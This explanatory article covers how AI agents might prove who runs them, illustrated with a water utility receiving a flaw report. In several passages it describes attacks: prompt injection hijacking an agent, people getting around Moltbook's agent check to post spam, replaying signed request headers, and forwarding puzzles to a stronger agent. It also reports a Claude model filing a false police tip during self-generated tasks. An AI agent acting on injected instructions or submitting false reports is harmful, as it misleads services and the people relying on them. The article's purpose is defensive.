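# How AI agents can prove who they are without revealing dangerous capabilities

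## What an AI agent may have to prove

Agent authentication means showing strangers three things about an AI agent: who runs it, which model it uses and whether a given text came from it. An AI agent is a model together with the software, instructions, tools and permissions that let it act. It can fill in forms, send mail, run other programs and buy things, often with nobody watching each step. Agents already contact websites, companies and public offices, which have to decide what to believe about them. Most authentication methods come from older work on computer security, and NIST, the US standards agency, said in August 2026 that identity systems have had many of the same difficulties for decades. One difficulty is worse with agents, because the most persuasive evidence a capable agent can offer is often a demonstration of something too dangerous to share.

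### A message to a water utility

Suppose a message reaches the security desk of a water utility. The sender says it is an agent run by a well-known AI company, which it names. It reports a flaw in the software that controls the utility's pumps and valves, and offers the details to anyone at the utility who can receive them. Nobody on duty has ever dealt with the company.

The message could be genuine. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had told 680 open-source software projects about 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers reports of flaws that AI agents find in other people's software, including commercial products.

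The letter could equally be the start of an attack, since it would suit someone who wanted a named contact close to the control room. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, described a report showing that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that water utilities use to run their equipment. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported that a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure was already under way that summer.

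The message could also be a mistake. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was false. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026). Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone at Anthropic meant harm. With a signature on the form, the police would have known in July whom to contact, though the tip would still have been false.

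### Six claims in one message

The sender of the message to the utility makes six claims. Each needs its own evidence, and it is easy to accept good evidence for one as proof of another.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that could not |
|---|---|---|
| A named operator stands behind the message | A digital signature that matches a key on the company's own website | The company's name, logo and mail layout, which anyone can copy |
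| A given model is running | An attestation: a statement, signed by hardware, about the software loaded on a machine | The agent's own statement about which model it is |
| This text came from that model | A watermark in the text, or a signed record of its origin | A style that sounds like the model |
| The sender has a certain ability or piece of knowledge | A demonstration of the flaw on a test copy of the software | A list of flaws that the company's models found elsewhere |
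| The sender has authorization for what it does or asks | A permission signed by the owner of the system, with a scope and an end date | A valid signature from the operator |
| The sender means well | A long record of good conduct and an operator who answers for damage, though both leave room for doubt | A correct description of the flaw, which an attacker would have too |

Authentication establishes that a sender is the party it claims to be, while authorization establishes that the sender has permission to do what it asks to do. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can establish either one without the other: knowing which software made a request does very little to help the service decide whether to grant it, and the service can confirm that an agent has the authority for an action without learning which person gave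 it.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to open-source software, and to closed-source software only where the company has obtained authorization for the research. Much industrial control software is closed-source, so even an authentic report about it from a company with such a policy should include some account of who permitted the testing. If it doesn't, the utility's duty officer can start by asking who did.

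Proving who sent a report doesn't prove that the flaw exists, either. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from Claude models by early November and confirmed 94.2 percent of them. The company sent another 3,225 findings to software maintainers without that check, and warns that some may be false positives. The confirmation rate is high enough that a report from a proven sender is worth reading at once, but the utility would still have to test the flaw for itself.

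Intent is the hardest of the six to prove. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's emerging identity layer for agents will show who a visitor is but leave open whether to admit them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) seek advice on several questions, including how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Whatever the answer, a dishonest sender can claim good intent as easily as an honest one. An agent may also stop following a well-meaning operator. Someone can plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads (prompt injection), and the hijacked agent then works for the outsider under the operator's valid credentials.

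One response is to make less depend on intent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends three checks on every consequential request: the operator's signature, an unexpired permission for the exact action, and the service's own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. The limits hold even if an outsider has hijacked the agent. A water utility can do something similar by accepting reports from anyone but giving no reporter access to live pumps.

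### Who stands behind an agent

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. The verifier, here the officer on the security desk, receives the agent's message and must decide what to believe about the sender.

An agent's developer and operator are often different. A two-person consultancy can rent a large company's model, give it tools and use it on industrial software. A hurried reader can easily confuse "an agent run by the company" with "an agent that uses the company's model", but the two descriptions point to different people when something goes wrong.

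An AI agent is not a legal entity, so it cannot be held responsible in court. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes identity binding, which means authenticating a person or corporation and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to licence plates and vehicle registries, which connect a car to a driver.

### Why identity is harder for agents than for people

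When a bank opens an account, it takes for granted that the customer has one body, is in one place at a time and remembers last week, none of which it can rely on with an AI agent.

Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, can copy them and run many copies at once. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that nobody can ensure that only one copy is running without tying it to particular hardware. Thousands of copies may be working at the same time, for different people and with different instructions. Chan and colleagues use the term agent instance for the model and its supporting software as set up for one user, with its own history, memory and tools, and note that two instances of one model may deserve different treatment. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) had already proposed giving identifiers to instances, down to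 a single chat session. If an agent of the named company sent the utility an accurate report last month, that is some evidence about the company, but weaker evidence about the instance writing today.

The model behind a name can also change. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation under it and then swaps in a malicious model. The identifier keeps working. Honest operators also replace the model behind an identifier when they upgrade, and there is no settled rule for whether the upgraded agent is still the same agent. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for long-lived agent identities, can record that events before and after a model change belong to one identity, but it explicitly does not determine whether the result is still "the same mind".

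Even an agent that nobody has copied or altered is not fully predictable, because the same weights can give different answers to the same input. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential verifying an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behavior.

They go further and argue that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles, because systems built for people are inadequate for agents. NIST advises building on the existing standards. Whether those standards are enough depends on what the utility wants to know. They work well for establishing who answers for the message, because the operator is an ordinary company with an address and a reputation to lose, but they work badly for establishing whether the message comes from the same agent that wrote last month.

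There is little official guidance for the utility's situation. Booth and colleagues limit their first effort to agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. In November 2026 the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments.

### Four tools from cryptography

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Changing any part of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a long document or a model's weights. Anthropic's dashboard lists a hash for each of 7,349 findings but withholds each finding's details until its disclosure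 period ends. Readers can then check the details against the hash. Cryptographers call a value published for this purpose a commitment.

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the owner gives to everyone. The owner can use the private key to make a digital signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Small numbers can show how RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works. Suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message's hash is 4.

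- To sign, the owner raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. That remainder, 16, is the signature.
- To check, the utility raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash of the message it received.

If someone alters the message in transit, its hash becomes, say, 5, and the check fails. With a number as small as 33, a forger could try every possible signature. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, so there are far too many signatures to try.

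A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact message. The utility has to learn from some source other than the message whether the key belongs to the company.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a prover can convince a colour-blind verifier that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The verifier holds one ball in each hand, puts them behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty right answers, the verifier can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red. Computers use arithmetic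 to prove statements in a similar way, such as that a certain program has an input that makes it fail.

### How a proof can give away too much

The quickest way to convince the utility that the flaw is real would be to send a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the system. But everyone who opened the message could then attack the pumps, including the duty officer, the contractor she forwards it to, and any intruder who already reads the utility's mail. Sending a live access code creates the same problem. If an agent quotes a control panel's current password, it shows that it knows the password, but not who it is or how it got the password, and it leaves a copy in another inbox. Encryption protects the message in transit but not after someone opens it.

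A credential may disclose more than the verifier needs even if it contains nothing dangerous. The utility needs to know that a company answers for the agent and how to reach that company, but not the name of the engineer who started the job or a permanent serial number that other organisations could use to recognise the same agent elsewhere. Flanagan is particularly concerned about identifiers that let separate services link one person's activities, since an agent's tasks can expose what the person wanted and why. A traveller's instructions to an agent might mention a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that their employer is not supposed to know about, which would reveal much more than a list of airline websites.

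Chan and colleagues stress that an agent can be bound to a legal identity without making that identity public. A record could be open only to authorized parties, for instance in a legal action, or it could disclose only that some real person is responsible. That may be enough for a restaurant booking, but a utility that receives an agent's report of a flaw in its pump controls needs a name and a telephone number.

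## Why knowing secret codes does not show who is speaking or what they intend

Suppose the message to the water utility gives no telephone number but quotes the four-digit code that staff use to unlock the pump control panel. The code is correct, and the duty officer has never seen it outside the building, so she might well conclude that the sender is someone the utility already trusts.

When a sender gives a correct code or performs a feat to prove who it is, this is good evidence that it has access to the secret or ability, but much weaker evidence of its identity. It can also be a reason to doubt the sender's intentions.

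### From knowing the code to being trusted

The officer's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The sender knows the code.
2. Only a trusted party could know the code.
3. So the sender is a trusted party.

The first premise, that whoever sends a correct code knows it, is almost always true, because a random guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The officer should still avoid telling the sender whether the code is right, because a sender who learns the result of each guess can keep guessing until one is correct.

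The second premise describes how the utility meant to use the code, but other people may know it today. A thief may have read it in the utility's mail or found it on a contractor's laptop. A leak can also give secrets to people who never went looking for them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reportedly had a data breach in February 2026 that exposed about 1.5 million of the keys its agents use to log in (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*). Anyone with a copy of the exposed keys could have quoted a real agent's key.

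People also share codes for good reasons. For example, an engineer reads the panel code to a contractor over the phone, the contractor types it into a repair ticket, and an AI agent that summarises repair tickets stores it in its memory. After that, nobody at the utility could list all the people and programs that know the code.

Insiders are a harder case because the utility did trust them with the code. Kim Philby worked for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, from 1933, and once ran British intelligence's counterintelligence operations against the Soviet Union. His career appears in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), a declassified article by the CIA officer Richards Heuer that Clark transcribed in *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al*. Philby could have given any password his colleagues asked for. They trusted him with their secrets, but he did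 not deserve that trust. The officer's argument first uses "trusted" to mean that someone was given secrets, then to mean that they deserve trust.

### What the code does to the probabilities

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much the code should change the officer's view of who sent the message. Suppose 90 percent of messages like this one come from hoaxers with no access to the utility's systems, 5 percent from intruders who have broken in, and 5 percent from genuine agents of the named company. A hoaxer can only guess, so it has a 0.0001 chance of quoting the right code. An intruder quotes it half the time. A genuine agent quotes it one time in ten, because most genuine agents will have tested the software on their own copy and never seen the code, and a careful agent that did see it would usually leave it out.

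Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, is easiest to apply here by counting what happens in 100,000 messages.

| Sender | Messages | Chance of quoting the code | Messages that quote it | Share of those messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoaxer without access | 90,000 | 0.0001 | 9 | 0.3% |
| Intruder | 5,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 83.1% |
| Genuine agent | 5,000 | 0.1 | 500 | 16.6% |

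The code makes it 99.7 percent likely that the sender has real access, which all but rules out a hoaxer. The officer is right to think a genuine agent is more likely than before, as the probability has risen from 5 percent to about 17 percent. But the probability of an intruder has risen from 5 percent to about 83 percent.

To compare the genuine agent with the intruder, she can leave the hoaxers out and multiply two ratios:

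odds after the code = odds before the code × (chance that a genuine agent quotes it ÷ chance that an intruder quotes it)

Before the speaker quoted the code, the odds that it was the genuine agent rather than an intruder were 1 to 1. A genuine agent had a 0.1 chance of quoting the code and an intruder had a 0.5 chance. Dividing 0.1 by 0.5 gives one fifth, so the odds afterwards are 1 to 5. The code could favour the genuine agent only if genuine agents were more likely than intruders to quote it. *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, an article on the CIA's website, calls evidence diagnostic when its probability differs between hypotheses. The code is diagnostic by this definition, but it is evidence that the speaker is an intruder.

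The answer depends on the starting numbers. If there were ten genuine agents for every intruder, a sender who quoted the code would still probably be genuine, but the odds would have dropped from 10:1 to 2:1. If both kinds of sender quoted the code equally often, the odds would not change. Starting from even odds, the officer could be 90 percent sure that the sender was genuine only if genuine agents quoted the code about nine times as often as intruders did. It is hard to see why they would, unless the utility had given them the code.

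### When a signal separates honest senders from hostile ones

In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence developed a theory of signalling, which explains when an action can reveal something hidden about the person who takes it. In his example, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. The degree separates able applicants from the rest only if able applicants need less effort or money to get it.

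For the utility, suppose that being believed is worth the same amount, *v*, to an honest sender and a hostile one. Sending the signal costs the honest sender *c*₁ and the hostile sender *c*₂. The signal separates them when

*c*₁ < *v* < *c*₂

because the honest sender then finds it worth sending and the hostile sender doesn't. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are equal, no value of *v* can lie between them.

A technical feat costs an honest and a hostile agent about the same. Both may run the same model with the same tools, and finding a flaw in a pump controller takes the same work whatever the agent's operator plans to do with the flaw. If the search costs $3,000 in computing and being believed is worth $10,000 to each agent, both will pay for it. If the utility asks for a harder feat that costs $12,000, both will give up.

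In practice, the two senders are unlikely to value being believed equally. An honest company gets thanks and perhaps some good publicity, while an attacker might get into the control room. If that access is worth $50,000 to the attacker, the $12,000 feat deters only the honest company. The feat may even cost the attacker less, since it need not ask for permission or take care to avoid damage.

### True secrets from a planted source

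Intelligence services have long had to decide whether to believe defectors and informers who bring secrets. Even if the secrets are true, the source may still be working for the other side, which can choose what to give away.

On 30 December 2009 a Jordanian doctor, Humam Khalil al-Balawi, came to a CIA base near Khost in Afghanistan for his first meeting with the agency's officers. Jordanian intelligence had recruited him to report on al-Qaeda. He set off a bomb under his clothes, killing himself, seven CIA officers and contractors, his Jordanian handler and an Afghan driver.

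Al-Balawi had given good evidence of access. According to Garber's *The Triple Agent*, a review of Joby Warrick's book of that name, al-Balawi sent his handler a video of himself with a close aide to Osama bin Laden. He then wrote that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second in command, and the medical details he gave matched what the CIA already knew. Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010) printed in full a message that Leon Panetta, then the agency's director, later sent to staff. Panetta wrote that al-Balawi had supplied information that checked out independently and had "confirmed access within extremist circles". He added that a relationship with such a man could have been very productive "if he was acting in good faith", but the CIA had not fully vetted him.

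The warnings about al-Balawi concerned his behaviour more than his information. Darren LaBonte, a CIA officer in Amman who worked with the Jordanian handler, worried that too many people were involved, that the case was moving too fast and that al-Balawi was dictating the terms. Twenty-five days before the attack, a Jordanian intelligence officer told a CIA counterpart that al-Balawi might be a double agent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA inquiry finds ‘systemic breakdowns’ in Afghan bombing that killed agents*. The counterpart did not tell headquarters or the CIA's people in Afghanistan.

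Suspicion can also be mistaken. Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer, offered his services to the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected two years later. The agency decided he was a plant, confined him and interrogated him as an enemy. One of its officers compiled an 835-page report on the gaps and contradictions in his story. The agency eventually accepted him as genuine and hired him as a consultant in March 1969.

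Heuer found that many of the supposed contradictions fitted a genuine defector as well as a false one, so they had little value as evidence. For example, Nosenko had given three different dates for joining the KGB. A liar might do that, but a spy coached by the KGB would probably have got such an important date right.

The information Nosenko gave away was stronger evidence that he was genuine. The Washington Times (2007) quoted Heuer as saying that Nosenko had identified, or provided leads to, some 238 Americans. His defenders argued that the KGB would never have given up so much to plant one man. Their argument meets the signalling condition, because a real defector loses little by exposing his former employer's operations, while the employer loses the operations. But it still depends on how much the KGB lost, because Michal Goleniewski, a Polish intelligence officer who defected in 1960,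 had warned that in extreme cases the KGB would sacrifice some of its own agents to improve the standing of a spy inside a Western service.

The officer at the utility can ask the same question about the panel code. An intruder loses very little by quoting it, particularly one who has already found another way in.

### Puzzles that only an agent should pass

Several websites and researchers now use puzzles to check that a visitor is an AI agent. These puzzles reverse the CAPTCHA, which asks web users to show they are human. The puzzles measure something narrower than the phrase "verified agent" suggests.

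Moltbook's check is an arithmetic word problem with stray symbols scattered through it. According to the instructions Wilson and colleagues gave their own agents, the agent has to remove the symbols, find two numbers and an operation, and return the result to two decimal places within five minutes. Its post stays invisible to others until it succeeds, and the site suspends the account after ten failures.

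*When Agents Talk* (2026), by 10a Labs, describes in general terms how people got round the site's check. They solved the puzzle themselves or had a language model solve it, then used ordinary programs to post through agent accounts. The report found two coordinated spam campaigns that put out about 5,000 posts in one minute at their peak. Passing the check therefore shows only that someone or something with the account's key got a garbled sum solved in five minutes, not that an agent wrote the post. The check also did little to keep out posters with bad intentions. Of 228,684 posts from January and February 2026, 10a Labs classed 3,378 as malicious, including attempts to steal credentials.

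*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a more demanding test, called aCAPTCHA, designed to separate agents from both people and simple programs. In each of three rounds, the visitor receives a dense technical report, averaging 682 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a question with a short answer. The later reports rely on conclusions from earlier ones without repeating them, so the visitor has to remember those conclusions. The visitor must send each answer over the web within 15 seconds.

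Xu and colleagues tried this on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 20 sessions. Its median time was 7.1 seconds a round, and in 18 sessions it never went over the limit. But it didn't pass every session. Some ended early on a wrong answer, and the 47 rounds recorded were enough for at most 15 complete sessions.

The evidence on people is weaker still, because no human took the test. The researchers calculated from published reading and typing speeds that a person who reads every word would need at least 148 seconds a round. Someone who searches the text for a name from the question might be quicker, but the reports are written to make keyword searches difficult, and fifteen seconds would still be very tight.

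A visitor that passes aCAPTCHA has shown it can use the web, reason about a text and remember earlier rounds, all at machine speed. Xu and colleagues say that passing does not establish a lasting identity, and that the design cannot keep out a fully capable agent with hostile aims.

In October 2026 two of the same researchers proposed a check with a more modest goal. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a way for websites to tell whether a language model took part in an interaction, so that cheap scripts cannot flood services meant for agents. A program inserts randomly chosen facts into a prepared report of several hundred words and works out the answer to a question about them. The visitor sees only the report and the question.

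Eight language models answered 100 questions each and got 772 of the 800 answers right, or 96.5 percent, with individual scores from 85 to 100 percent. Two simple text-matching scripts scored 21 and 4 percent on the same questions. One right answer is only moderate evidence that the respondent is a language model, because the average model is less than five times as likely as the better script to give one. Three right answers in a row would be much stronger evidence. If each question were an independent trial, the better script would get three in a row less than 1 percent of the time, and the average model about 90 percent of the time.

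Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour, without asking them anything. They recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site by twelve people and by various scripts and agents, then trained four classifiers on details such as timing and page activity. The classifiers averaged 95.8 percent accuracy on shopping tasks not included in their training, but two of them misclassified about one in eight script visits as agent visits. The study was small, with only 24 visits by people in its test set.

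A right answer to the Proof-of-Agentness puzzle is evidence that a language model read the report, though a patient person could also answer it unless the website set a deadline. It is not necessarily evidence of what the visitor will do next. Xu and Li note that a visitor can use a model to get in and then use a script for the rest, and that a malicious agent can solve the puzzle like any other. If the utility put the puzzle on its reporting page, the genuine agent and the intruder's agent would each pass about 96% of the time, so a pass would not change the odds that a visitor was the genuine agent rather than the intruder's.

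### Secrets agreed in advance

One objection is that people often successfully identify each other by secrets. For example, criminals can now clone a person's voice from a recording, and a family can protect itself by agreeing on a code word. If a mother gets a call in her daughter's voice asking for money, she asks for the word.

This works because the mother and daughter chose the word together, in person, before the call, and the mother knows who else was in the room. In this step, which security engineers call enrolment, the verifier establishes who someone is by some other means and ties a secret to that person. When the mother later hears the word on the telephone, she can rely on that earlier identification. Someone who hears the same word from a stranger, with no memory of agreeing on it, learns nothing about who the stranger is.

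Suppose that, in the numerical example, the utility had met the company last year and enrolled it by giving it its own code for reports like this one. A genuine agent would quote that code 99 percent of the time, and an intruder perhaps one time in a thousand. Among the same 100,000 messages, 4,950 genuine agents, 5 intruders and 9 lucky hoaxers would quote it. A message with the code would then have a 99.7 percent chance of coming from a genuine agent.

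The panel code had no such history with the company. The utility gave it to its own staff, so at best, knowing the code would suggest that the speaker was one of them.

Anyone who overhears even a properly agreed word can use it, so the family should choose a new one after saying it on a line they don't trust. The word identifies the daughter, but it doesn't show that her request is sensible or that nobody is coercing her. It also doesn't help two parties who have never dealt with each other. A company can partly solve that problem by publishing a public key, which lets strangers check an agent's signed messages without learning the secret used to sign them. The standard for signing web requests describes some of the limits of this method.

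### Rare feats, patience and warnings

If the message solved a problem that everyone except one company's model had failed to solve, the solution would at first be evidence of which model had produced it. But the officer would have to know that no other model could solve the problem, including models that other companies have not released. The evidence would also weaken as competitors caught up, and once the solution was public, anyone could copy it.

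The sender may also have got the solution from someone else. A person who barely plays chess can take on two grandmasters by post by copying each one's moves to the other, so that the grandmasters are really playing each other. An intruder could forward the utility's puzzle to a stronger agent in the same way. A time limit makes this harder, but in the aCAPTCHA trial an agent typically had almost eight seconds to spare, which is plenty of time to forward a question and return the answer. Even if completing a task did identify the model, it would reveal little about the operator, since customers who rent the model could have it do the same task.

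A sender might also offer its restraint as evidence, pointing out that it had the code but opened no valves. This rules out an attacker who wanted to do damage at once, but not one willing to wait. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who spied for the KGB, took the minutes when the CIA and British intelligence planned a tunnel in Berlin to tap Soviet military telephone lines. According to Heuer, Blake's arrest strongly suggested that the KGB had known about the tunnel from the beginning and had let it run for 11 months to protect him. Al-Balawi was also patient, supplying information for months to prove his connections, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *CIA ignored Jordanian intelligence before suicide bombing in Khost, Afghanistan*.

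An agent's restraint is stronger evidence that it is genuine when more attackers would have struck by now. Suppose 99 percent of genuine agents and 80 percent of intruders would do no visible harm for a month. In the original example, a month without visible harm would then raise the probability that the agent is genuine from about 17 percent to about 20 percent. The officer also can count only the harm she has noticed.

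A warning is better evidence because an attacker can lose something by sending one. An unknown flaw in a pump controller is valuable to an intruder but loses most of that value once the utility fixes it. An honest sender loses nothing from the fix. A detailed warning therefore at least partly meets the signalling condition, and the officer should give it some weight.

The officer should not treat a reported flaw as strong evidence that the sender means well. An intruder with two ways in can report one and still use the other. The flaw may already be known to other people or be too awkward to exploit, in which case the sender gives up little by reporting it. If the message comes with a program to repair the flaw, that program may itself be the attack. An attacker may also be willing to give up one flaw to gain a trusted contact near the control room. In many cases, the officer won't be able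 to tell what the sender has lost by writing.

### What happens when a verifier demands a feat

A utility that read only messages quoting the code would do worse than one that ignored the code. In the original example, only 3,009 of the 100,000 messages quote the code, and 2,500 of those come from intruders. The utility would also discard 4,500 of the 5,000 messages from genuine agents.

Senders would also adapt to the rule. An honest agent that had found the flaw on a test copy would learn that its report will be ignored unless it breaks into the live system. Some operators would give up. Others might let their agents break in to get a code, which could damage the pumps, would probably be illegal, and would make honest agents look just like attackers in the utility's logs. Asking for more impressive proof, such as briefly changing the pressure in a pipe, would mean asking agents to carry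 out the attack itself. There are safer ways to show that a flaw is real that don't require breaking in or posting a working exploit.

Each demonstration also leaves another copy of the code in the utility's mail. Even if the officer never finds out who sent the message, she knows the code has almost certainly reached someone outside the staff. That is reason enough to change it that day and investigate how it got out.

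## Signing requests so that a stranger can tell whose agent it is

If a water utility and an AI company have never dealt with each other and so have no agreed code word, the company can sign its agent's requests and publish, on its own website, the key for checking the signatures. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, describes how to do this for ordinary web traffic.

### Names, internet addresses and passwords

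A program making a request to a website normally includes its name in a line called the user agent. Anthropic's crawler, a program that collects web pages, uses the name ClaudeBot, but any other program can use that name too. In the summer of 2026, the security company GreyNoise recorded scanners that copied ClaudeBot's line exactly while they looked for files where careless site owners leave passwords and cloud keys. The scanners used ClaudeBot and five other AI crawler names from the same 824 internet addresses, none of which was on the lists that the crawlers' real owners publish.

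Measured rates of fake AI crawler requests vary widely. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) covered two weeks of traffic under 16 AI crawler names in July 2025 and found that 5.7 percent of the requests were fake. For ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI uses when ChatGPT fetches a page for someone, the rate was about one in six, with 2 million fake requests a day and 10.1 million real ones. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* gives much lower rates for February 2026, the highest being nearly 2.4 percent for PerplexityBot. In a single site's log, described by its owner in Search Engine Journal, 27 of 33 requests under AI assistants' names were fake. HUMAN and DataDome both sell protection against bots, and each counted only traffic to its own customers, so none of these figures is a good estimate for the web as a whole.

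DataDome also sent requests under fake AI names to roughly 700,000 of the world's most visited websites, and most returned the page as usual. Many of those pages are open to anyone under any name, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The fake name matters where a site gives known crawlers something it refuses to other visitors.

An internet address is harder to fake than a name. A site that compared each visitor's address with the published lists would have caught all of GreyNoise's scanners. But many agents run on machines rented from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and rents neighbouring ones to other people. HUMAN found that nearly all the fake ChatGPT-User requests came from the same Microsoft network as the real ones, some of them from addresses just outside the ranges OpenAI lists. An agent's operator could buy addresses of its own. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated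 traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that this is slow and expensive, and that the addresses may come with a previous owner's bad reputation.

A website can use the agent's public key to check signatures but not to make them, so the operator can use one key pair for every site without arranging it with each of them first. If the operator used one password for every site instead, any site could pose as the agent at all the others. Separate passwords would prevent this, but the operator would have to arrange one with each site before the agent's first visit.

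### How an agent signs a request

Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and Major works at Google. They wrote the current draft of Web Bot Auth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's record. The method has five steps.

1. The company creates a key pair. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth*, a set of instructions for operators, uses Ed25519, a signature scheme with short keys.
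2. It publishes the public key in a small file, called a key directory, at a fixed place on its website.
3. For each request, the agent's software chooses which parts to sign. These must include the name of the site it is contacting (or the full address of the page) and the address where the company publishes its keys.
4. The software writes those parts out as lines of text, signs the text with the private key, and adds three headers, which are lines of information at the top of a request.
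5. The site reads the company's address in the request and fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy. It then rebuilds the same lines of text from the request it received and checks the signature.

Suppose the company's agent sends its report through a form on the utility's website. The domain names below are invented, the key identifier and signature are shortened, and the long header is split across several lines.

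```
POST /reports HTTP/1.1
Host: utility.example
Content-Type: text/plain
Content-Length: 53
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://company.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796115600;
    expires=1796202000;
    keyid="pK7x...";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Rd9Q...:

We found a flaw in your pump software. Call 555-0142.
```

| Field | Meaning |
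|---|---|
| `POST` | The method. POST sends data to a site, while GET asks for a page |
| `/reports` | The path, which identifies the page on the site |
| `Host` | The site's name, which appears in the signature as `@authority` |
| `Content-Type`, `Content-Length` | The kind of data in the body and its length in characters |
| `Signature-Agent` | The address where the company publishes its keys |
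| `Signature-Input` | The list of signed parts, in brackets, followed by details of the signature |
| `sig1` | A label that links the three signature headers |
| `created`, `expires` | 9 a.m. UTC on 1 December 2026 and the same time the next day, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key, which tells the site which key in the directory to use |
| `tag` | A label showing that the signature is meant for Web Bot Auth |
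| `Signature` | The signature itself |
| Last line | The body, which contains the report |

The agent signed this text:

```
"@authority": utility.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://company.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796115600;expires=1796202000;
    keyid="pK7x...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

If anyone changes a character of it, the check fails. But the report and its telephone number are not in it.

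The fifth step is risky for the utility because its software has to visit an address that a stranger chose. An attacker could name a machine inside the utility's own network and use the check to reach it. Meunier and Major advise verifiers to refuse private addresses and to limit the size of the reply and how long they wait for it.

### Reusing a signed request

Anyone who sees the three headers can copy them. HTTPS, the usual encryption for web traffic, hides them on the way to the utility, but an intruder might later read them in a server log that records whole requests. If the intruder finds them at 10 a.m. on 1 December, they remain valid for another 23 hours, because the agent used the longest lifetime that Meunier and Major recommend.

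In that time, the intruder can send the utility a report with its own telephone number in place of the company's. It can also request any other page on the site, use another HTTP method such as DELETE, or send the original report repeatedly. All these requests pass the check, and the utility records them as the company's. The intruder can't use the headers at another website, because the signature covers the name of the utility's site.

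The agent can prevent most of this by signing more of the request.

| Added to the signature | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Turning a POST into a DELETE | A separate signature for each method |
| Path | Using the signature on another page | A separate signature for each page. The check fails if a server along the way rewrites the path |
| Full address | Also changing the query, the search terms or record numbers after a question mark | The check fails if a server along the way puts the query in a different order |
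| Body digest, a hash of the body | Changing the report or the telephone number | The agent needs the whole body before it can send the headers, and the site must hash the body again |
| One-time number, or nonce | Sending an exact copy | The site must remember each number until the signature expires |

For the utility's form, the body digest matters most. If the signature covered only the method and path, the intruder could still replace the telephone number, and the officer would call the intruder believing that she had checked the sender. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic only requests pages and has no body. But a site can refuse a request and ask for a signature that covers more, and the utility has good reason to do so. Its software then has to check the signature and also hash the body and compare the result with the digest, because otherwise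 the intruder could change the body and leave the signed digest alone.

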